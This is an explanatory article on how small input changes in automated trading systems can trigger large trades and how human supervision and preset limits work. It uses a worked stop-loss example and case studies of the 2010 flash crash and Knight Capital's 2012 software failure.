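# Automated trading: how small input changes cause large unexpected trades, and what human supervision can do

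## How automated trading turns inputs into orders, and where people supervise it

Automated trading is the buying and selling of financial assets by software. The software decides at least some features of an order (whether to place it, when, how much to trade, at what price) without a person. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, European Union law still treats trading as algorithmic if a person intervenes during the process. Automated trading systems take in prices, order data, news and account records, and send out orders, often faster than anyone can follow. A small change in the inputs usually causes a small change in the orders, but since 2010 a false headline, a mistyped number and a stretch of old program code have each set off trading far out of proportion to the error.

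### From data feed to trade

Suppose a program trades one company's shares on the news. A data feed delivers a headline, and a language model scores it −0.6 on a scale from −1 (very bad for the company) to +1 (very good). The program's decision rule is to sell 500 shares whenever the score falls below −0.5, so it drafts an order to sell. Before the order leaves the firm, it must pass pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block it. This order passes both a size limit, which might reject any order above 1,000 shares, and a price collar, which might reject any price more than 2 percent away from the last trade.

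The order to sell 500 shares then reaches the exchange's order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell, by price and quantity. If the best offers to buy are for 300 shares at $50.00 and 400 shares at $49.98, the sale uses up the first offer and half of the second. The best price open to the next seller is now $49.98, and the two-cent drop is the order's price impact. The size of the impact depends on liquidity, which is how much traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price far. If buyers had wanted 5,000 shares at $50.00, the same order would not have moved the price. The exchange publishes the trade, and other programs read the new price from data feeds.

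Real systems have more layers. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, gives the example of a currency dealer that streams prices to its clients. Language models turn news, central bank data and analysts' reports into signals. A second layer of models predicts prices, measures the dealer's own exposure and estimates what a trade will cost. Trading algorithms then choose how, where and when to trade. The last layer, outside the AI, applies limits on position, size and price. The language models are several steps removed from the market because they are slow.

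The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), in which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority examined ten trading firms, found that many run the checks in this last step on an internal server, so an order that breaches a limit cannot leave the firm. But limits on size and price don't test whether the headline was true, so the 500-share sale would pass even if the headline were a hoax. Some firms also check whether incoming market data look plausible. This comes closer to the problem, but false data that look plausible would still pass.

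### Four kinds of program

An execution algorithm splits a large order into many small ones and sends them over time. For example, it might split a $100 million currency order into 100 trades of $1 million. The BIS Markets Committee's *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a study by a group of central banks, estimated that these algorithms carried out 10 to 20 percent of the world's spot currency trading, or $200 billion to $400 billion a day.

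A market-making program offers to buy and sell at the same time, earns the difference between the two prices, and is designed to keep its holding close to zero. A news-reading program turns text into a signal or directly into an order.

A trading agent is a system, built on a large language model, that reads data and news and decides which trades to make. It is hard to say how many of these agents trade real money. FMSB reported in February 2026 that, as far as it understood, firms were not using generative AI in direct trading applications, but it based this on discussions with its members and covered only wholesale markets. In the same month, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), said it had added AI in algorithmic trading to its guidance for supervisors because of the extended use of AI in this area.

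### Why a small change can become a large trade

Small input changes can cause large trades partly because trading rules use thresholds. A rule that sells below −0.5 does nothing at a score of −0.49 but sells 500 shares at −0.51, and slightly rewording the headline could make that difference. Researchers call a small change to a model's input a perturbation, whether it is accidental or deliberate. A perturbation has no effect on the order when the score is far from the threshold, so a system can look steady through long testing and still change its order over a trivial difference.

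Software can also turn one error into many wrong orders, or into orders that are far too large. A rule that covers 400 stocks can send 400 orders on a single bad reading. If a program fails to record that an order has gone through, it may keep sending the order until something stops it. If a program multiplies an input to set the size of its orders, a misplaced decimal point in that input can make every order ten times too large. FMSB notes that programs that choose which exchange an order goes to may make simple decisions, but they make them at great scale and speed.

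A program's trades can also feed back as inputs, either to other programs or to itself. The BIS Markets Committee describes a loop in which a small change in the market returns to the algorithm as input and triggers bigger changes. For example, suppose an execution algorithm sells a fixed share of market volume. When turnover rises in a crash, the algorithm sells faster to keep its share, and its sales add to both the turnover and the pressure on the price. FMSB describes a market-making program that treats price moves caused by its own trades as a signal, and so trades even faster. Similar algorithms at different firms can also react to the same event at the same time, so that their many small orders affect the market like one large order.

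Feedback does not always make a price fall worse, because an algorithm that happens to be buying during the fall supports the price. Market participants told the committee that some execution algorithms had kept trading steadily through flash crashes in currencies (steep falls that happen and largely reverse within minutes) when most market-making programs had stopped offering prices. The committee also found no sign of feedback in the turbulence of March 2020, but participants said the swings had been too small to trigger the algorithms' built-in controls, so that episode is a weak test. The committee had too little data to establish what part execution algorithms play in flash crashes.

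### A worked example: ten stop-loss orders

A stop-loss order sells automatically once the price falls to a set level. For example, ten programs might each hold 1,000 shares, with stop-loss orders one cent apart from $99.99 down to $99.90. If the price slips from $100.00 to $99.99, the first program sells. Whether the others also sell depends on how far each sale pushes the price down.

| Sale | Next stop-loss level | Price after the sale, if each sale costs half a cent | Price after the sale, if each sale costs a cent and a half |
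|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $99.98 | $99.985 | $99.975 |
| 2nd | $99.97 | no sale | $99.960 |
| 3rd | $99.96 | no sale | $99.945 |
| 10th | none left | no sale | $99.840 |

If each sale lowers the price by half a cent, the price stops at $99.985, above the second program's level, and the selling ends after 1,000 shares. If each sale lowers the price by a cent and a half, the first sale takes it below the second program's level, the second sale takes it below the third's, and so on until all ten programs have sold and the price is $99.84.

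The chain continues if each sale lowers the price by at least the gap to the next threshold. If each sale lowers the price by *i* and the thresholds are *g* apart, then after *k* sales the price is 99.99 − *ki* and the next threshold is 99.99 − *kg*, so the price has reached it whenever *i* ≥ *g*. If the gaps are uneven, the chain continues as long as the total price drop is at least the distance from $99.99 to the next threshold. For instance, if the programs at $99.97 and $99.96 dropped out, the chain would stop after two sales, with the price at $99.96 and the next order at $99.95.

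The two cases differed only in liquidity. The input was the same one-cent slip, and every program followed its owner's instructions exactly. None of the owners could have predicted the chain reaction from their own records, because stop-loss orders are not public.

Something like this seems to happen in real markets. In *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets*, Osler (2002) studied 9,655 customer orders, worth over $55 billion, at one large bank. Stop-loss orders to sell clustered just below round numbers, and stop-loss orders to buy clustered just above them. Minute-by-minute data for three currency pairs showed that exchange rates moved unusually fast after reaching those levels. To test whether stop-loss orders were setting each other off or just executing in a single burst, Osler compared them with take-profit orders. These sell after a rise and buy after a fall, so they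 push against the trend and cannot set each other off. Exchange rates reacted more strongly at stop-loss levels than at take-profit levels, and the reaction lasted longer, for hours but not days.

The evidence is indirect because the orders date from 1999 and 2000 and the exchange rates from 1996 to 1998, so Osler had to infer where the stop-loss orders lay from a pattern observed later. Osler also says that stop-loss orders are not the only cause of sudden moves, and not necessarily the main one. Still, traders' accounts are consistent with stop-loss orders contributing to such moves. According to a Deutsche Bank note that Osler quotes, the dollar triggered a wave of stop-loss selling on 7 March 2002 when it fell through 130.50 yen and another at 130, and once below 129.80 it dropped to 129.40 within seconds.

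The worry is older than high-speed trading. On 12 October 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* reported fears about portfolio insurance, in which investors use computer models to decide when to sell as prices fall. A week later, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent in one session, still the largest one-day fall on record according to Bernhardt and Eckblad in *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. Portfolio insurers made roughly 40 percent of that day's sales of stock-index futures, excluding sales by market makers, but regulators disagreed about how much they were to blame (Carlson 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*).

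### Where people come in

People can supervise an automated system before trading starts, before each order, or during trading. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, sets a general test that applies to all three in its consultation paper *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026): the person needs the ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

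Under **prior approval** (often called "human in the loop"), a person must accept each order before the system sends it. The FSB considers this suitable where accuracy matters more than speed. The reviewer must know what a normal order looks like, read each one properly, and refuse a bad one after accepting hundreds of good ones. The last is difficult, and the FSB advises firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything unchanged. Volume is also a problem, because a trader can approve a $100 million order but can hardly approve each of the 100 pieces an execution algorithm splits it into.

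Under **live monitoring** ("human on the loop"), the system trades by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The person has to notice that something is wrong, work out roughly what, and act. Some providers of execution algorithms alert users when conditions change sharply during an order, so that they can speed it up, pause it or abort it. The most drastic tool is the kill switch, which cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending more. A person or an automatic trigger can activate it.

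A person monitoring trades live reacts too slowly to catch the first bad trade, and can at best cut short a run of them. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied races in which several trading firms try to act on the same price at once. They used 2.2 billion messages sent between firms and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The most common race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs around a quarter of a second just to press a button in response to a signal, which is long enough for 25,000 such races in a row.

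Under **preset limits**, people set the bounds in advance and software enforces them. The FSB's nearest term is "human in command", which also covers deciding how much freedom to give the system. People have to choose limits while markets are calm that will still be right when prices move sharply. Firms try to reduce the guesswork. The FCA found that some sent small pilot trades into the live market and studied the results, and many required approval from several departments before deploying an algorithm. It also found firms whose inventories did not specify who was allowed to operate each algorithm. Exchanges also set limits, above all the trading halt or circuit breaker, a pause imposed by rule after a large price move. The spot currency market has no market-wide version, so safeguards there are up to each firm. FMSB reports that wholesale trading systems remain under human supervision,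 which partly means supervision of this kind, where a person may have made the decision months earlier.

The three kinds of supervision would affect the ten stop-loss orders differently. With prior approval, ten people at ten firms would each see a request to sell 1,000 shares near a price the owner had chosen. None would have grounds to refuse, although the delay might give buyers time to arrive. Someone monitoring a single program would see one ordinary sale and a falling price. A preset rule against selling below $99.95 would stop the chain of sales after the third, with the price at $99.945. The software would block the fourth and fifth orders because the price had already passed their levels of $99.96 and $99.95, and the first three sales would not push the price down to the levels of the last five. But if the price then kept falling for some other reason, the rule would prevent all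 seven remaining owners from selling, even though they had placed stop-loss orders to get out of a falling market.

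## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: a selling program that watched volume and ignored price

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and regained most of the loss almost as quickly. The Dow Jones Industrial Average was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and closed down 348. The staffs of the US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. The report's summary, reprinted in edited form in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), describes a nervous market and one very large automated order.

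The order was for E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. Bad news about European government debt had unsettled markets since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5 percent, and offers to buy E-minis in the order book had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

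At 2:32 a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The staff report does not name the seller, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, a firm in Kansas. The firm chose to sell through an execution algorithm rather than hire an intermediary or have its traders enter the orders by hand. It set the algorithm to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

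The same firm had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, or under 250 a minute. On 6 May the whole order took about 20 minutes, or 3,750 contracts a minute. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* reports that the firm wanted to finish before the market closed at 4 p.m. Selling evenly until then would have meant about 850 contracts a minute.

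| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:46 to 2:49 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fall from $39.98 to one cent |
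| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

### Why more trading made the program sell faster

Linking sales to volume is an ordinary way to handle a large order, based on the assumption that a busy market can absorb more selling. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, called the seller's method legitimate and consistent with market practice. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute, 9 percent is 1,800, and selling 75,000 contracts takes about 42 minutes. At 100,000 contracts a minute, 9 percent is 9,000, and the order takes about 8 minutes. But the program sells at this faster rate whether the extra 80,000 contracts come from new investors who want to buy and hold or from a few firms selling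 the same contracts to one another over and over.

On 6 May much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, which buy and sell in huge numbers but rarely hold much for long. They were probably the first buyers of the program's contracts. According to the staff report, they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of all volume, which implies that the whole market was trading roughly 100,000 a minute. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The report calls this a "hot potato" effect. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although buyers who intended to keep the contracts had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

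A simple model shows how often contracts must change hands for the program's selling to keep growing. Suppose other trading makes up 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09 × (20,000 + *ks*) in the next. If nobody passes the contracts on, *k* is 1 and the program settles at just under 2,000 contracts a minute. If *k* is 5, it settles at about 3,300. If *k* is above 11.1, which is 1 divided by 0.09, it sells more every minute until it has nothing left. In the real market, other investors were also selling heavily, so volume could rise even if traders passed contracts on less often.

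The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, an average of 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, or about 6,700 a minute. By then the worst was over in the futures market, and the price rose despite the faster selling because buyers had come back.

### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28, the offers to buy left in the order book covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate's banking committee for the exchange's owner, said that the price had just dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1 percent, in about half a second. Sales of only 1,100 contracts, about 1.5 percent of the fund manager's order, were enough to cause this drop.

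The drop set off an automatic safeguard against chains of stop-loss orders like the ten in the earlier example. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in the *Journal of Finance*, explains how it works. If waiting stop-loss orders would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 points, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers for five seconds, during which traders can still enter, change and cancel orders. The exchange then holds an auction to set a new price, and normal trading resumes.

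A five-second pause is too short for a person to find out why a market is collapsing. A trader already at the screen could perhaps cancel or send an order, and a program could do much more. Still, the staff report says that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, and CME Group credits the pause with the recovery.

The timing supports this, but the public data feed also changed at nearly the same moment. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, had been reaching the feed later and later since about the start of the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the feed began to label these trades as late. Buyers may have returned because they could now tell old prices from new ones. The researchers call this explanation preliminary and add that the pause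 may have been needed before the data problem could clear. The staff report did not consider data delays a primary cause of the crash. The two explanations are hard to separate with only one such afternoon to study.

### From futures to shares at one cent

The fall had already spread to shares through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it is expensive. When the E-mini fell below the value of the shares in the index, arbitrage traders bought E-minis and sold either the shares or SPY. This supported the E-mini's price and pushed share prices down. From 2:41 to 2:45:27 the E-mini lost more than 5 percent and SPY more than 6 percent.

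Many individual shares traded at their most extreme prices after that, while the E-mini was already recovering. More than three minutes after the futures pause, Accenture fell to one cent a share. Aldrich and colleagues also cite a trade in Apple at almost $100,000 a share.

These prices came from stub quotes. Market makers had to keep offers to buy and to sell in the order book at all times, and a firm that did not want to trade could meet this requirement by offering to buy at a penny or to sell at $100,000. Normally nobody trades at such prices because better offers come first. When the better offers disappeared, an order to sell at whatever price was available went through at a penny. Many of the orders came from small investors, including stop-loss orders that the fall had triggered.

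Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors traded about 2 billion shares, over 98 percent of them within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, took place at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel all of these trades. For a share that had cost $40 at 2:40, they would have cancelled a sale at $16 but not one at $17. Many market participants complained to the regulators' staff about this cut-off and how the exchanges had arrived at it.

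### How cautious staff removed the buyers

At about 2:45, automated systems at many of the firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares stopped trading. The firms had programmed them to stop if prices moved beyond preset limits, so that traders and risk managers could assess the market before resuming.

According to the firms the regulators interviewed, staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, how much the firm had already gained or lost, whether it was close to its risk limits, and whether its systems could cope with the volume. They also worried about cancellations. If a firm bought a share at $10 and sold it at $30, and the exchange later cancelled only the purchase, the firm would owe a share it did not have. Because so many prices were falling at once, some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

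Some firms came back with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, and others offered to trade smaller amounts. A significant number withdrew completely. Some switched to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold in many shares, and their traders could keep up with only a few. Firms that usually filled small investors' orders themselves began sending most of those orders to the exchanges, adding to the competition for the few remaining buyers.

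Pausing seems a reasonable precaution for a single firm. Its staff knew that buying on false data could ruin it, and a few minutes is not long to check. But many firms paused together, which protected each of them and made the market worse for investors whose orders were still arriving. When a firm pauses its own system, its offers to buy disappear while everyone else can go on selling. A pause by the exchange stops buying and selling at the same time, so orders can build up on both sides.

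Human judgement also helped to end the episode. The staff report says that buyers and sellers returned as firms had time to react and check their data and systems, and by about 3:00 most shares were trading at sensible prices. This took roughly a quarter of an hour, which was quick for such an investigation but too slow to help investors whose Accenture shares had sold at a penny.

People had more time and control before 2:32. Someone at the fund manager chose the 9 percent rule over the slower mix of methods the firm had used before, on a day when the market was visibly under strain. A minimum price would have stopped the program partway down, but would have left part of the firm's holdings unprotected in a falling market. A minimum duration would have avoided that problem unless the market kept falling, and would have capped the program's response to rising volume.

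The existing market-wide trading halts did not trigger that day. The SEC and the exchanges responded by creating a common pause for individual shares, so that firms would not each have to improvise one. Under a pilot scheme the SEC approved on 10 June, trading in an S&P 500 share stopped for five minutes on all US markets if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The SEC extended the scheme to more shares and some funds in September, and later replaced it with price bands known as Limit Up-Limit Down.

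### What caused the crash

In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that the crash had "no one culprit". Later debate has mostly been about how much weight to give the 75,000-contract order.

CME Group objected that the order was too small a part of the market to blame. It made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 5 percent of sales in the three and a half minutes when the price fell fastest. More than half of it went through while the price was rising. A program with a 9 percent target could fall below 5 percent because the target applied to the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9 percent of the old figure is 4.5 percent of the new one.

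These figures are consistent with the staff report's, but they compare the order with total volume, which counts a contract again each time traders pass it among themselves. Net selling is a better measure because it leaves out contracts that a trader bought and sold again. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors with a lasting reason to sell sold just over 80,000 contracts net, about 35,000 of them through the program. Investors with a lasting reason to buy bought only about 50,000. Without the program, the two sides would have been nearly equal if everyone else had behaved the same way. That is a strong assumption, but the order was large by this measure. CME Group also had an interest in the answer, since the crash began in its market.

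Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, did not significantly change how they traded in response to price changes while the price was falling on 6 May. The study used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. It picked out 16 accounts that traded most often while keeping their holdings small, and compared the second-by-second changes in those holdings with changes in the price. The 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days. Slower market makers did change their trading pattern, and never held more than 1,500 contracts. The two groups together had far too little capacity to absorb an order to sell 75,000.

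This is good evidence that high-frequency traders did not suddenly change their behaviour, but it does not show that they were harmless. According to the same study, they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price dropped further. Behaviour that does little damage in a deep market can do a lot when hardly any buyers are left. The study also offers only limited independent support for the staff report, because the report drew on an early version of it and all four of the study's authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

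In a 2011 paper summarised by Kirilenko and colleagues, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara looked for signs of weakness before the order. They studied "order-flow toxicity", the risk to market makers of trading with people who know more than they do. Their measure, VPIN, is based on how lopsided trading is within blocks of equal volume. A block with 7,000 contracts sold by eager sellers and 3,000 bought by eager buyers has an imbalance of 4,000, or 40 percent. When blocks stay lopsided, market makers tend to lose money and have reason to leave. The researchers found abnormal readings in the hours before the crash. That would help explain why there were so few buyers at 2:32, but because the warning lasted for hours, it cannot explain why the price gave way at 2:41 in particular.

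In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. They argue that arbitrage broke down, so a seller in one market could no longer reach buyers in the others. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, Yueshen says that prices for the same shares diverged across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares where this happened first were the first to crash. At the widest gap, the E-mini was over 1 percent cheaper than SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen had the fund manager's trading records, and estimate that selling into this cut-off market cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6 percent of the order's value.

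This complicates the staff report's account that arbitrage spread the fall to shares, but both can be true if arbitrage worked at first and then failed. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Traders may also have given up on arbitrage because prices were already moving too fast, in which case the selling partly caused the breakdown.

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated how far an order of this size should have moved the price. Their formula, fitted to about 400,000 large orders in US shares, predicts much bigger effects in index futures than conventional estimates do, but it still gives a fall of only 0.61 percent, against an actual 5.12 percent. This suggests that the order's size alone was not enough to cause the fall. They suggest that unusually rapid selling may have magnified the effect. The formula leaves out both the speed of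 selling and the fragility of the market, so it cannot be used to measure how much each contributed.

In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of trading in order to mislead others. Sarao allegedly filled the E-mini order book with large offers to sell, at prices far enough above the market that nobody would accept them. The authorities' experts argued that such a one-sided order book pushed prices down and so also contributed to the crash. CME Group (2015) responded that both it and the regulators had found that the futures market did not cause the crash, though it would look at new information. This claim is hard to reconcile with the staff report, which places the first of the day's two liquidity crises in the E-mini. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in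 2016.

Sarao's plea did not settle whether the fake orders caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined the E-mini order book to the millisecond, at the ten best prices on each side. Sell offers piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the market, as the allegations predict. On the sample days they tested, imbalances that deep in the book had little or no effect on later prices. They judged it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and found the data consistent with the staff report's explanation, a stressed market plus a large and badly executed order. They could not rule out that some trading programs reacted to the fake orders and drove other traders away, because outside researchers do not have the specifications of the programs running that afternoon.

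## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012: one server, old code and 45 minutes of unwanted trades

Investigators could trace Knight Capital's failure more precisely than the flash crash, because Knight's began inside one firm's software. Knight, a broker and market maker in New Jersey, accounted for about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. In roughly the first 45 minutes after the market opened on 1 August 2012, one of its systems traded over 397 million shares while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled its case against Knight. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

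### How a correct marker started the wrong program

The system was a router called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. Knight was updating it for the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, a new scheme for small investors' orders. The SEC had approved the scheme on 3 July, and it was due to start on 1 August.

Orders for the scheme carried a flag, a field that could be set to "yes". Knight's programmers reused an old flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Knight planned to replace Power Peg with the new code, so that the flag would have only its new meaning.

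Power Peg originally included a counter. If a customer wanted 500 shares, the router might send out five orders for 100 shares each. The counter added up the shares bought, and at 500 the router stopped. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. The move disconnected the counter from Power Peg, so if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders however many shares it had already bought.

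Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Installing software in stages is normally sensible, but it was unlikely to reveal this fault because the exchange's scheme had not started, so presumably no live orders were using the flag yet.

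The flagged orders arrived on 1 August. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this to SMARS, and the eighth server kept sending orders.

The only change in the input was the flag, which was correct, so a check for implausible data would have found nothing wrong. The same flag value meant one thing on seven servers and another on the eighth, so Knight could have found the fault only by comparing the servers or checking their output.

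### From 212 orders to 4 million trades

The 212 customer orders led to over 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second on average. That is about 19,000 executions and 1.9 million shares per order. The average execution was only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of single orders would probably have let nearly all of them through.

Bloomberg News reported at the time, citing two people briefed on the matter, that the old software had multiplied trades by one thousand. The SEC describes no fixed multiplier. Because the counter was not working, the total depended on how fast the server sent orders and how long it ran. The error might have been small if the server had run for only a minute, and could have been several times larger than it was if the server had run all day.

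By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want in 80 stocks, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. Its buying had pushed prices up and its selling had pushed them down, so it stood to lose on both when it reversed the trades. The final loss was $461.1 million (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*), about 7 percent of the combined positions.

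In 37 of the stocks, Knight's executions made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before. Some other investors got worse or better prices than they would have otherwise.

The exchange cancelled trades at prices 30 percent or more away from the opening price, which affected only six of the 140 stocks it reviewed. After the flash crash, regulators had set rules for which trades an exchange could cancel. In a statement excerpted in the law firm CMS's *SEC* (2012), the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said these rules and the new trading halts for individual stocks had helped limit the damage. The cancellation rules gave other traders certainty but left Knight with nearly all of its mistaken trades.

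### The warnings before the market opened

Knight's computers had produced a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Some flagged orders, separate from the 212, were for trading before the official opening, and SMARS processed them without setting off the runaway trading. But between about 8:01 a.m. and the opening, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled".

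Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the episode by making such messages part of its monitoring.

The web operations engineer John Allspaw is more sceptical in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). He asks whether Knight's systems had sent such emails before, whether the recipients trusted them, and whether the emails contained enough information to act on. The SEC's findings do not answer these questions. The phrase "Power Peg disabled" could also have looked like a statement of the obvious to someone who knew that Knight had retired Power Peg nine years earlier.

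Still, the emails included the names of the router and the function at fault, which staff spent the next hour looking for. Anyone assigned to read them would have had almost 90 minutes to ask why a retired function was producing errors on the day of a software launch. Warnings can fail even when a trader sees them, as on-screen warnings did at Citigroup in 2022.

### What staff saw, and why they did not stop the system

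Senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened. They were using PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, which showed positions only after trades had gone through. PMON sent no automatic alerts and could not block orders. It did not display each account's limits, so users had to know them already. It also lagged when volume was high, and on 1 August some of its reports were inaccurate.

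The unwanted shares were going into an internal account called the 33 Account. Knight used it to temporarily hold several kinds of positions, including trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. Because the account mixed positions from different sources, staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares were coming from.

Exchange officials called Knight at about 9:35 to ask about unusual price swings, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). In an analysis described by the journalists Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, the exchange's trading volume in all stocks that morning rose from 12 percent above its previous seven-day average in the first minute to 116 percent above by the third. It peaked at about six times the average at 9:58.

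If Knight's trades had been spread evenly over the 45 minutes, only a ninth of them would have gone through by 9:35. The true share was probably smaller, since volume was still rising. Cutting the connection during that first phone call could therefore have prevented most of the loss.

Traders at other firms were baffled that nobody used a kill switch. One reason is that Knight had no procedure for serious incidents. The SEC said that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system went on trading. To switch off only the router, they had to know that it was to blame, and they looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause, according to Bloomberg News. They could have disconnected the whole firm without knowing the cause, but that would have interrupted a business that handled a tenth of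 US share trading.

As a market maker, Knight had to stay open unless there was a major error, while other high-speed traders could stop whenever they sensed trouble (Fortune, 2012). This was clearly a major error, so the obligation is a weak excuse in hindsight, but it may have made staff reluctant to stop trading before they were sure.

Knight's staff might also have expected criticism for stopping. Allspaw (2019) compares Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted its own trading for about three hours in July 2015 after finding a software problem. Critics had blamed Knight for carrying on, and some then blamed the exchange for stopping over an ordinary glitch. A written rule would at least have let Knight's staff stop the system without defending the decision as their own.

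According to the *Journal*, the exchange called Knight several times before deciding to shut the firm off. The SEC does not say how the trading ended.

### A repair that spread the fault

In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The SEC found that this "worsened the problem", because further incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC doesn't say when this happened or how many extra orders were involved, so it is unclear how much it added to the loss.

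Engineers normally go back to the last working version when new software misbehaves. On Kitchen Soap, Allspaw objects that the SEC makes this response look surprising, when many engineers would have done the same. Knight's staff knew that they had just changed the software and that something had gone wrong on its first day in use, but not that the trouble came from the one server they had failed to update.

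The old version had been safe only because no orders used the flag. By the morning of 1 August customers' orders were using it, and they still did after Knight removed the new code. Restoring the old software would have worked only if Knight had also stopped accepting flagged orders or cleared the flag from them. If staff had disconnected the router first, they could have tested each repair without sending real orders to the market.

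### Which automatic limit would have ended it

Knight had several automatic checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but these could not catch an error that began inside the router. The table compares four limits that could have applied to orders leaving the router. The times assume that Knight's unwanted positions grew steadily, by about $2.5 million a second, to their final total of $6.65 billion.

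| Limit | What Knight had | When it would have stopped the trading |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each order's price | A cap 9.5 percent from the best market price, which did not cover orders for the opening auction | Never, because the 212 orders were for the opening auction |
| Position limit on the 33 Account | A $2 million limit with no link to order entry | After about 1 second |
| Position limit for the whole firm, set at $100 million for illustration | No such limit with a link to order entry | After about 40 seconds |
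| Comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | None | At the first order beyond what a customer had asked for |

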